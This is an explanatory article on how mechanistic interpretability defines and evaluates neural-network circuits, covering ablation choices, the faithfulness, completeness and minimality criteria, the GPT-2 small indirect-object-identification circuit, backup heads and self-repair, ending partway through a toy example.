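# What counts as a circuit in a neural network: definitions and the criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality

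## What a neural circuit is and how its boundary is drawn

A circuit is a part of an artificial neural network that researchers hold responsible for one particular behaviour, such as detecting a curve in an image or picking the right name to finish a sentence. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks by recovering an algorithm that a person can follow from millions or billions of learned numbers. Because training sets these numbers and nobody writes the algorithm down, the claim that certain parts of a network do a certain job is a hypothesis. Researchers test it mostly by switching parts off and observing how the output changes. They customarily judge it by three criteria: the circuit should behave like the whole network (faithfulness), include everything the network uses for that behaviour (completeness), and contain nothing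 superfluous (minimality).

The term "circuit" is less settled than these criteria might lead one to expect. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, survey its uses and quote the researcher Neel Nanda, who called it "a fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term". This is partly because people use the word loosely, and partly because a trained network has no marked boundaries between a circuit and the rest of the network. The boundary therefore depends on how researchers represent the network and what they substitute for the parts outside the circuit.

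### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. At first the vector encodes little more than the token's identity and position. Each layer then adds to it through attention heads and MLPs, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from the tokens up to that point, and brings over a mixture of "values" from those that match. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which are then converted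 into probabilities for the next token.

Because every component reads from the stream and only ever adds to it, the input of each component is a sum of earlier outputs, and one can write that sum out. Yu and colleagues do so for a single layer with two heads, h₁ and h₂, and one MLP, f. If x₀ is the initial vector, the output is

x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + f(x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀)).

Each term in a sum corresponds to an edge from the component that produced it to the component that reads it. The result is the computational graph, which here has five nodes (input, two heads, MLP, output) and nine edges. Six paths lead from input to output, e.g. directly, through h₁ alone, or through h₁ and then f.

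Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the same transformer can be drawn as a graph in several equivalent ways, each with a different unit to remove. Removing the node h₁ changes the residual stream for everything downstream. Removing the edge from h₁ to f deletes what h₁ contributes to f but keeps its direct contribution to the output. Removing a path deletes a single chain of steps and keeps every other chain that runs through the same components.

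Finer units produce a larger graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in much of this literature, has twelve layers with twelve heads and one MLP each, so 156 components. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report that it has 32,491 edges. Counting each head's queries, keys and values as three separate inputs gives this total: 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. With a single input per head, the model has only 11,611 edges. There are far more paths. At every layer, a path can skip the heads or pass through one of twelve, and can skip the MLP or pass through it. This makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths in all. Miller and colleagues accordingly describe evaluation by paths as often intractable, and most studies work with nodes or edges.

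### Five definitions

The word "circuit" entered the field through image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the vision model InceptionV1 and defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted edges between them. A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often just one neuron, and the essay's glossary allows edges only between adjacent layers. In one example, an early curve detector connects to a more refined one in the next layer through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights follow the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. Detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the refined one. This evidence comes from reading the weights, and Olah and colleagues also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand to see whether it would resemble the original. A circuit in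 this sense explains how one feature arises from others and need not reach the network's output.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recounts how later studies of language models widened the definition from features to whole components. The most influential of these studies, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The circuit's nodes are attention heads at particular token positions, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge are coarser than what Olah and colleagues had in mind. Heads are practical units because anyone can list the 144 in GPT-2 small, whereas features have to be found first, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things (one in InceptionV1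 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs). But a head may also do several jobs, and a circuit made of heads includes all of them.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, selected edges instead of nodes. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, their algorithm kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Selecting edges defines a circuit more specifically, because a head can stay in the circuit while nearly all of its connections are removed.

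None of this wording is strict enough for a proof. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, formally define a circuit as any subgraph of a network's graph of neurons that contains at least one path from some input nodes to some output nodes. By this definition the whole network is a circuit, and so is a single chain of neurons that computes nothing of interest. They measure a circuit's quality separately, by the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the network. They also distinguish the circuit, which is where a computation happens, from the interpretation, which is the algorithm it carries out, and they count only the two together as an explanation. Hanna and colleagues instead include quality in the definition, so that the circuit for a task is the smallest subgraph that behaves faithfully on it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations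 Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a causal graph that reproduces the model's output on the task, and does not require the graph to be a subgraph of the network. A trivial graph of any chosen size then always qualifies, which is a good reason not to define a circuit by matching outputs alone.

Yu and colleagues make the most demanding proposal, which they call a "sheaf". It is a set of edges and individual weights that still performs the task when everything else in the model is set to zero. They argue that circuits are hardly worth discovering if they cannot operate on their own.

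| Definition | Nodes | What one selects | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Features | Features and the weights between them | Nothing; the evidence lies in the weights |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads at token positions | Nodes | Takes its average value over other sentences |
| Conmy and colleagues | Heads and MLPs | Edges | Takes its value from an altered input |
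| Méloux and colleagues | Neurons | Any subgraph that links input to output | The definition leaves this open |
| Yu and colleagues | Heads and MLPs | Edges and single weights | Becomes zero |

Researchers have not settled on one definition since. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows both components and features as nodes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues call any sparse subgraph a circuit if it recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. They acknowledge that what counts as a circuit then depends on the method, which is probably the most accurate description of current practice.

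### From a subgraph to a function

A subgraph doesn't define a function until we specify what replaces the inputs it would receive from the rest of the model. An MLP in the circuit, for example, takes the sum of all its inputs, and half of them may come from outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues handle this with "knockouts". The whole model M defines a function M(x) from inputs to logits. To get the circuit's function C(x), they disable every node of M that is not in the circuit C and take the resulting logits. Disabling parts of a model in this way is generally called ablation, and everything outside the circuit is called its complement.

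For circuits made of edges, Hanna and colleagues write the rule as a formula. The input to a node v is

Σ [ iₑ · zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) · z′ᵤ ],

where the sum runs over all edges e from an earlier node u to v. The number iₑ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, zᵤ is the output of u in the current run, and z′ᵤ is the output of u on a second, "corrupted" input. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary model on the ordinary input. With none, it is the model on the corrupted input. In between, zᵤ can differ from its ordinary value even on an edge that belongs to the circuit, since the inputs of u may already be partly corrupted.

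The replacement value z′ can be chosen in several ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation uses the node's average output over a set of inputs, called the reference distribution. Resample ablation, also called interchange ablation, uses the node's value on one other input. Another variant adds random noise to the input embeddings. Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve what is constant across it.

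Researchers disagree about which replacement value is right. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later components may rely on a node's average output as a fixed offset, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. Hanna and colleagues cite the related worry that zeros push the model outside its normal range of activations, so it breaks even when the ablated nodes were unimportant. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, an earlier version of the work on sheaves, reply that nonzero replacement values often retain traces of the original input and make the test too easy. They attribute the noisy results to weak circuits rather than to a flaw in the test. In the 2025 version, they report that an IOI circuit found by Conmy and colleagues' algorithm picks the right one of two names in 51.6% of cases when everything outside the circuit is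 set to zero, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

That number is striking, but it does not refute the circuit as an answer to the question the algorithm was run to answer. A head that gives the same output on every sentence is irrelevant under mean ablation but may be vital under zero ablation. Mean and resample ablation find the parts that account for the difference between one input and another while the rest of the model stays in its usual state, whereas zero ablation finds a set of parts that works with the rest of the model removed. A claim about a circuit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ablation was used.

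Replacement can also run in two directions. The usual technique, activation patching, runs the model on a clean input that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted input that does not, then copies some activations from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the activations they replaced were necessary for it. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it. Miller and colleagues set out the four experiments this allows for a whole circuit. In a clean run, one can corrupt the circuit, which should destroy performance, or corrupt its complement, which should leave performance intact. In a corrupted run, one can restore the circuit, which should bring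 performance back, or restore its complement, which should have no effect.

Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run is a form of noising, but it tests whether the circuit is sufficient, because the model has to rely on the circuit alone. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run is a similar but more lenient test, because the clean signal can also spread through edges outside the circuit.

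### Where the boundary falls in one sentence

The standard example of the field is indirect object identification (IOI), the task that Wang and colleagues chose for GPT-2 small. If a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue it with "Mary". A simple algorithm can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. But the model must first predict that the next word is a name, rather than "the" or "his". The experimenter, not the network, determines whether this step counts as part of the circuit, through choices that look like technical details.

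A circuit's boundary depends partly on the reference distribution, the set of inputs over which activations are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that used the same templates but had three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated, e.g. "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The names vary across these sentences, so the average removes information about which names appear. But every sentence calls for a name at the end, so the average preserves that fact, and the circuit can leave out the components that establish it without performing worse. If the averages had come from the IOI sentences themselves, they would also have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, and the circuit could have left out the heads that detect the repetition, which are central to the algorithm. Wang and colleagues chose the three-name sentences to avoid this.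 They also averaged within each template separately, because the grammatical role of a given position differs between templates.

The corrupted input has a similar effect. Hanna and colleagues study the same task, but they change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", after which "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely. Because GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, changing a word cannot alter what the model computes at earlier words. Its computations at "Mary", the first "John" and the word after it are therefore identical in both runs, and cutting an edge that matters only at those positions does not change the output. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes "previous token heads", which copy information about the first "John" to the word that follows it. Removing this step hurts performance on the task when the corrupted input has three new names, but should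 have no effect when only the second "John" is replaced.

A circuit's boundary also depends on the measure used. Wang and colleagues use the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over more than 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the right name is only 49%. Most of the remaining probability goes to words that are neither name. A component that raises the scores of all names equally, which is roughly what predicting that some name comes next would involve, raises the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference. Under zero ablation, an experimenter measuring probability would have to include such components in the circuit, while one measuring the logit difference could in principle leave them out.

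Conmy and colleagues use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a circuit's full output distribution is from the model's. Yu and colleagues objected in 2024 that this penalises a circuit for words unrelated to the task, and preferred accuracy, which measures only whether the right answer scores highest. The choice of measure also affects whether a circuit should include components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the score of "Mary", the right answer in their example. A search for the best-performing subgraph would discard these heads, but a circuit meant to reproduce the model has to include them. To keep such components, Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effect.

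A circuit's boundary depends most visibly on the choice of unit. Wang and colleagues looked only at attention heads and left the MLPs switched on in all their main experiments. When they knocked out the MLPs one by one, only the first made much difference, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Their circuit contains no MLPs because MLPs were never candidates. Conmy and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues treat MLPs as nodes like any other in their graphs. Even with an agreed list of nodes, Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's apparent quality changes a great deal depending on whether keeping a node means keeping all of its outgoing connections or only selected ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, report that circuits made of components are consistent within a task but hardly specific to it, while circuits made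 of neurons are more specific and much less consistent.

The dataset underlies all these choices. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) stresses that a task such as IOI has no formal specification; the experimenter has only a collection of example sentences. The usual workflow returns one circuit per collection, which assumes that a single mechanism handles every sentence in it. If the model treats some of the sentences differently, the workflow will not show this. Miller and colleagues list six further choices that define a measurement: the granularity of the graph, the type of unit, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction, and whether one ablates the circuit or its complement. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

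### How researchers search for circuits

A graph with 32,491 edges has 2^32,491 subgraphs, too many to try, so circuit discovery relies on three families of shortcuts. The first tests edges one at a time. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output and permanently cuts an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold. It needs at least one run of the model per edge, which becomes prohibitive for large models, and its result can depend on the order of the cuts. The second family, attribution methods, estimates the effect of all edges at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's value, z′ᵤ − zᵤ, by the gradient of the loss at the receiving node, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate fails where the gradient is flat, so Hanna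 and colleagues use integrated gradients in a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points on the line between the corrupted and the clean input, five in their experiments. The third family trains a mask. In Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, every edge receives a number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted values. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together, with an incentive to switch off as many edges as possible, and a threshold then makes each of them 0 or 1. DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues for finding sheaves, trains such masks over weights as well as edges, replaces what it removes with zeros, and adds a penalty if the complement can still do the task. Unlike scores for single edges, masks can take account of how edges interact, but training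 them takes more compute. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* therefore uses attribution to narrow the graph before pruning it. Bhaskar and colleagues applied mask training to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.88 million edges, and found circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions that matched the full model's performance with about 0.04% of its edges.

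## The three criteria and their first test on GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit by hand, before these automated searches existed. They started at the output of GPT-2 small and looked for the attention heads that affect it directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on back to the names in the sentence. An explanation built this way can look convincing and still be wrong, so they proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as numerical tests of it.

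### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to identify the heads that find the names, drop the repeated one and output the other. They run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both. They then run the IOI sentence again, using one head's output from the second run and every other head's output from the first. If the logit difference changes, that head must affect the output without acting through other heads. They then repeat the procedure to find which heads act on the ones just identified.

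This produced 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The table shows what each class does in the sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store".

| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on similar information |
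| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, read the second "John" and turn the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out |

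Separate experiments support each label. The name movers place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the internal representation of a name through each head's weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five words. It did in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, and in under 20% for an average head.

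The S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John") took more work, because their output could mean "avoid the word John" or "avoid that position". Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one of these signals was reversed or scrambled, and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into the ordinary run. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok,

where S_pos is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and S_tok is the same for the word itself, with 0 for an unrelated name. So the position counts for more than twice as much as the word. "Drop the repeated name" describes the result correctly, but the model gets there mostly by avoiding a place in the sentence.

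### The criteria as formulas

Let F(C) be the average logit difference over IOI sentences when every head outside the circuit C is knocked out. F(M) is the same quantity for the whole model M. A circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. That is easy to compute, but it can miss half of a mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task alone. The model runs both and combines them with a logical OR. C₁ by itself is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses C₂ as well.

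Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

be small for every subset K of the circuit. Here C \ K is the circuit with the heads in K knocked out too, and M \ K is the whole model with only those heads knocked out. In words, if one damages the circuit and the model in the same way, they should go on performing alike. C₁ fails when K is the whole of C₁, because nothing is left of the circuit while the model still has C₂ and performs as before. With K empty, the formula reduces to faithfulness, so a complete circuit is always faithful as well.

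Minimality guards against the opposite mistake, a circuit padded with parts that do nothing. For every node v in the circuit there should be some set K of other circuit nodes for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. One might expect a simpler rule, that removing v from the circuit should hurt. But in the imaginary model, removing a node of C₁ from the full circuit C₁ ∪ C₂ changes nothing, since C₂ covers for it. Only after C₂ is gone, with K = C₂, does the loss of that node destroy the behaviour.

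For minimality, one well-chosen K is enough to show that a node belongs in the circuit. Completeness must hold for every subset, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, each of which would require running both the circuit and the model. In practice, a researcher can refute completeness by finding one K for which it fails, but not finding one doesn't confirm it.

Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. They drew ten subsets uniformly at random. They removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. They also ran a greedy search that builds K one head at a time. At each step, the search draws ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and adds the one whose removal changes the circuit's score most. They repeated the search ten times and kept the sets for which the circuit and the model differed most.

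### How the circuit scored

The model's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. This figure was measured with one ablation method and one metric, and Miller and colleagues later found that such percentages are sensitive to both.

The completeness result depended on how the sets K were chosen. For random subsets and whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model gave similar results. The greedy search found sets on which they differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the intact model differs from one with no preference between the two names. The definition covers every K, so the circuit is incomplete, and Wang and colleagues say that it fails the most challenging tests. They could not identify what was missing. The greedy sets mix heads from several classes (one has two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head),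 with no obvious connection between them.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, with effects of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Some, such as head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10), passed easily. Knocking out all four S-inhibition heads leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24, and restoring 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01. Others barely passed. For two of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues had to remove the name movers and the negative heads first, and even then the score moved only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test also ignores the direction of the effect. Once the other two name movers are gone, removing the third, head 9.6, raises the circuit's score by 0.20, and this counts as evidence that the head is needed. With a threshold as low as 1% and a free choice of K, the set of heads removed first, the test can exclude heads with negligible effects but gives little indication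 of how much a head contributes on an ordinary sentence.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few of the less clear-cut induction and duplicate token heads. Its score is within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, which was an early sign that one behaviour can have more than one faithful circuit. The score is probably this close partly because errors cancel. Without its negative heads the full circuit would score 4.07, more than the model itself, and losing the other heads lowers the score again. The smaller circuit is much easier to expose as incomplete. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads is enough, because this harms the smaller circuit far more than the model. Both circuits do about equally badly under the greedy search, the hardest test, so only the easier tests distinguished the better circuit from the worse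 one.

### Backup heads

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three they knew of. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before now wrote the right name to the output, and one of the negative heads had switched to supporting that name.

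They called eight of the new contributors backup name movers, counting the heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class. They acknowledge that this number is somewhat arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout on their own sentences. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this increase preserved the behaviour, they removed the name movers and fixed the backup heads' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57.

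Backup heads are hard to find with any method that ranks components by what they do in an undamaged model. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every such measure, with the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when ablated alone. They instead ablate each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scores 0.94 at recovering the eight documented backups, against 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact model.

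They also ran a narrower version of the completeness test, with K fixed as the three name movers, and compared how much the circuit and the model each lose when K is removed. The two losses differ by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, by 0.30 for the documented circuit, and by 0.24 for the circuit without the backups plus the eight heads from their own ranking. A cruder selection, of the heads with large effects in the damaged model, did better still at 0.18. But knocking out those heads did not reproduce the effect of knocking out the known backups, so a good completeness score can come from the wrong heads.

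### Self-repair beyond one task

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads were a product of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general cause, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

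McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers run on the changed input. Across 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named player plays, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the layer. But when one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these two effects were strongest, they together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed.

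*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of this repair. It studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, on general web text. If earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love". This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. Negative heads "repair" the IOI circuit because they have nothing to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. Backup heads instead attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so removing the name movers frees them to copy it.

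Part of the repair comes from a normalisation step, LayerNorm, and doesn't require any component to react to the ablation. Before a transformer computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output pointed in a similar direction to the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the number as a rough indication. They measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary training text, in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair widely, but it was partial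 and varied so much from word to word that they thought a single explanation unlikely.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think there is one. Instead of deleting a signal, they vary its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measure how much a later component r contributes to the answer at each strength. They find that the contribution follows a straight line,

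E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

If γ_r is negative, the component always opposes the signal, and weakening the signal weakens that opposition. A component that activated only after a failure would produce a step or a bend rather than a line. On this view, self-repair is a reduction in existing opposition, not a response to damage as such. Most of the evidence comes from a true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of 81 components had reliable slopes, 52 of them negative. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fit the line, all with negative slopes. These results are good support for a common pattern, but three heads don't fit it, and the theory doesn't explain why training produces components that oppose the signal.

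The dispute bears on what completeness should mean. The case for including the backup heads is that they also act in the undamaged model. In Gong and colleagues' measurements they contributed 0.57 to the intact model's logit difference, and Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names on ordinary text. But the completeness formula tests a circuit by damaging it, and one can object that a head that acts only after damage is no part of how the model completes a normal sentence. A reader who wants to know only what produces "Mary" in an undamaged run could reasonably accept a shorter list of heads than the completeness criterion demands.

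Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair a manageable problem when finding circuits. A search has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and partial repair seldom hides the few components that usually matter far more than the rest. But the search can go wrong on a narrow task. For example, someone who judged the name movers as a group by the 5% drop would conclude that they hardly matter.

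Self-repair may also be less of an obstacle in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models and compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still had a loss of 0.38 logits. Both kinds of repair, the release of suppression and the response of other components, shrank as model size increased. If this holds for other tasks, the small models that researchers can analyse by hand are also the ones where ablation is most misleading.

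### What hand analysis can settle

Hand analysis mainly produces an account of what each part does, which a list of edges from an automated search does not provide. Such an account can be used to predict the model's behaviour. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. Adding an extra mention of John instead caused no such errors, so the added length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. They also could not fully explain the examples, in which the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as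 well, something that never happens in the sentences they had analysed.

There are gaps within the original task too. Induction heads normally help a model to continue a repeated sequence, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how they come to signal a position here. They also ran out of time for some planned checks of the duplicate token heads. Labelling the components involves judgement as well. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent redo six published analyses, including two of IOI. The agent received the list of components and had to work out their functions by experiment. Its explanations often matched the human ones, but the underlying model had apparently memorised at least one of the papers, which weakens this evidence. The disagreements were more informative. Researchers had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a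 "previous token head", but over 150 passages of general text it attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases.

A careful account of one model does not carry over to the next. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. Even models with the same architecture and training recipe can have different circuits. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares training runs of one language model that differ only in their random seed. In one run a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, while another run needed five, with accuracies of 99% and 97% respectively.

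## Small constructed examples in which the criteria conflict

Wang and colleagues could test only a few dozen of the IOI circuit's millions of subsets. With a circuit that large, it is hard to tell how much a pass or fail depends on which subsets the researchers tried. A system with two or three nodes has at most eight subsets, so anyone can work out every score by hand. If a sensible circuit fails a criterion there, or a useless one passes, the cause must be the criterion itself.

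### Two paths joined by OR

Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits. In this smaller version, each sub-circuit is a single node. The input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is A OR B. An ablated node outputs 0. The score F is 1 if the output equals X for both values of X, and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit | F | Faithful | Complete | Minimal by Wang and colleagues' formula | Smallest faithful circuit |
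|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A alone | 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B alone | 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A alone is incomplete for the reason Wang and colleagues gave. Removing K = {A} drops the circuit to 0, but the model still has B.

The last two columns show two versions of minimality. Wang and colleagues ask whether each node matters after some set of other nodes is removed. Many later researchers ask only how small the circuit is. Yu and colleagues describe minimality this way, Makou and colleagues measure it as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit contains, and Rai and colleagues report that "sparsity" has become another name for it.

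A and B together are minimal under one of these versions of minimality but not the other. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, B belongs in the circuit because removing it when K = {A} lowers the score from 1 to 0. If the aim is the fewest parts, B is unnecessary because A does just as well alone. No circuit in this system is both complete and as small as faithfulness allows. If the aim is instead the smallest complete circuit, the result is A and B, which matches the formula's. A claim that a circuit is minimal therefore has to specify what the circuit must preserve as parts are removed.

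### A backup node

In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a forum post from the winter of 2023–24, Niels and Iván examined the three formulas. In one of their examples, a task has two halves, each worth 0.5. Node A does one half. Node B₁ does the other half and also suppresses node B₂, which takes over if B₁ is ablated.

The circuit {A, B₁} scores 1, like the model, and both its nodes pass the minimality test. But it is incomplete. With K = {B₁} the circuit drops to 0.5, while the model still has B₂ and stays at 1. Only the circuit with all three nodes is complete, and Niels and Iván think one can argue "both for and against" this requirement. They also point out that completeness often adds nothing to faithfulness. Five of the eight possible circuits here fail it simply because they are unfaithful. (Their table lists the empty circuit as complete, but it fails the formula when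 K is empty.)

The circuit {A, B₂} gets the same result as {A, B₁} on all three criteria, although B₂ does nothing in an ordinary run. The criteria are all functions of F, and swapping B₁ and B₂ leaves F unchanged. So no criterion computed from F alone can distinguish B₁, which contributes to the output in an ordinary run, from its backup, B₂.

Philosophers of causation distinguish overdetermination from preemption. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the difference with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, which is a problem for the counterfactual theory of causation, on which C causes E only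 if E would not have happened without C. Ablation experiments rest on this theory, so a search that removes one component at a time tends to miss redundant causes.

Mueller expects preemption to be the easier case, because ablating a single component should reveal the first cause, and ablating that one should then reveal the backup. But the first step fails if the backup is perfect. In Niels and Iván's example, the score stays at 1 when B₁ is ablated. The first step usually works in language models because, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes, backup heads tend to compensate for only part of the loss. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, and each has a measurable effect.

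### Two nodes that cancel

Niels and Iván's other example is a bigger problem for the formulas. Node A performs the task perfectly by itself, but the model's output is the sum of node A, a node that always outputs −1 and a node that always outputs +1. The two constants cancel when both are present, but including only one of them makes the output wrong.

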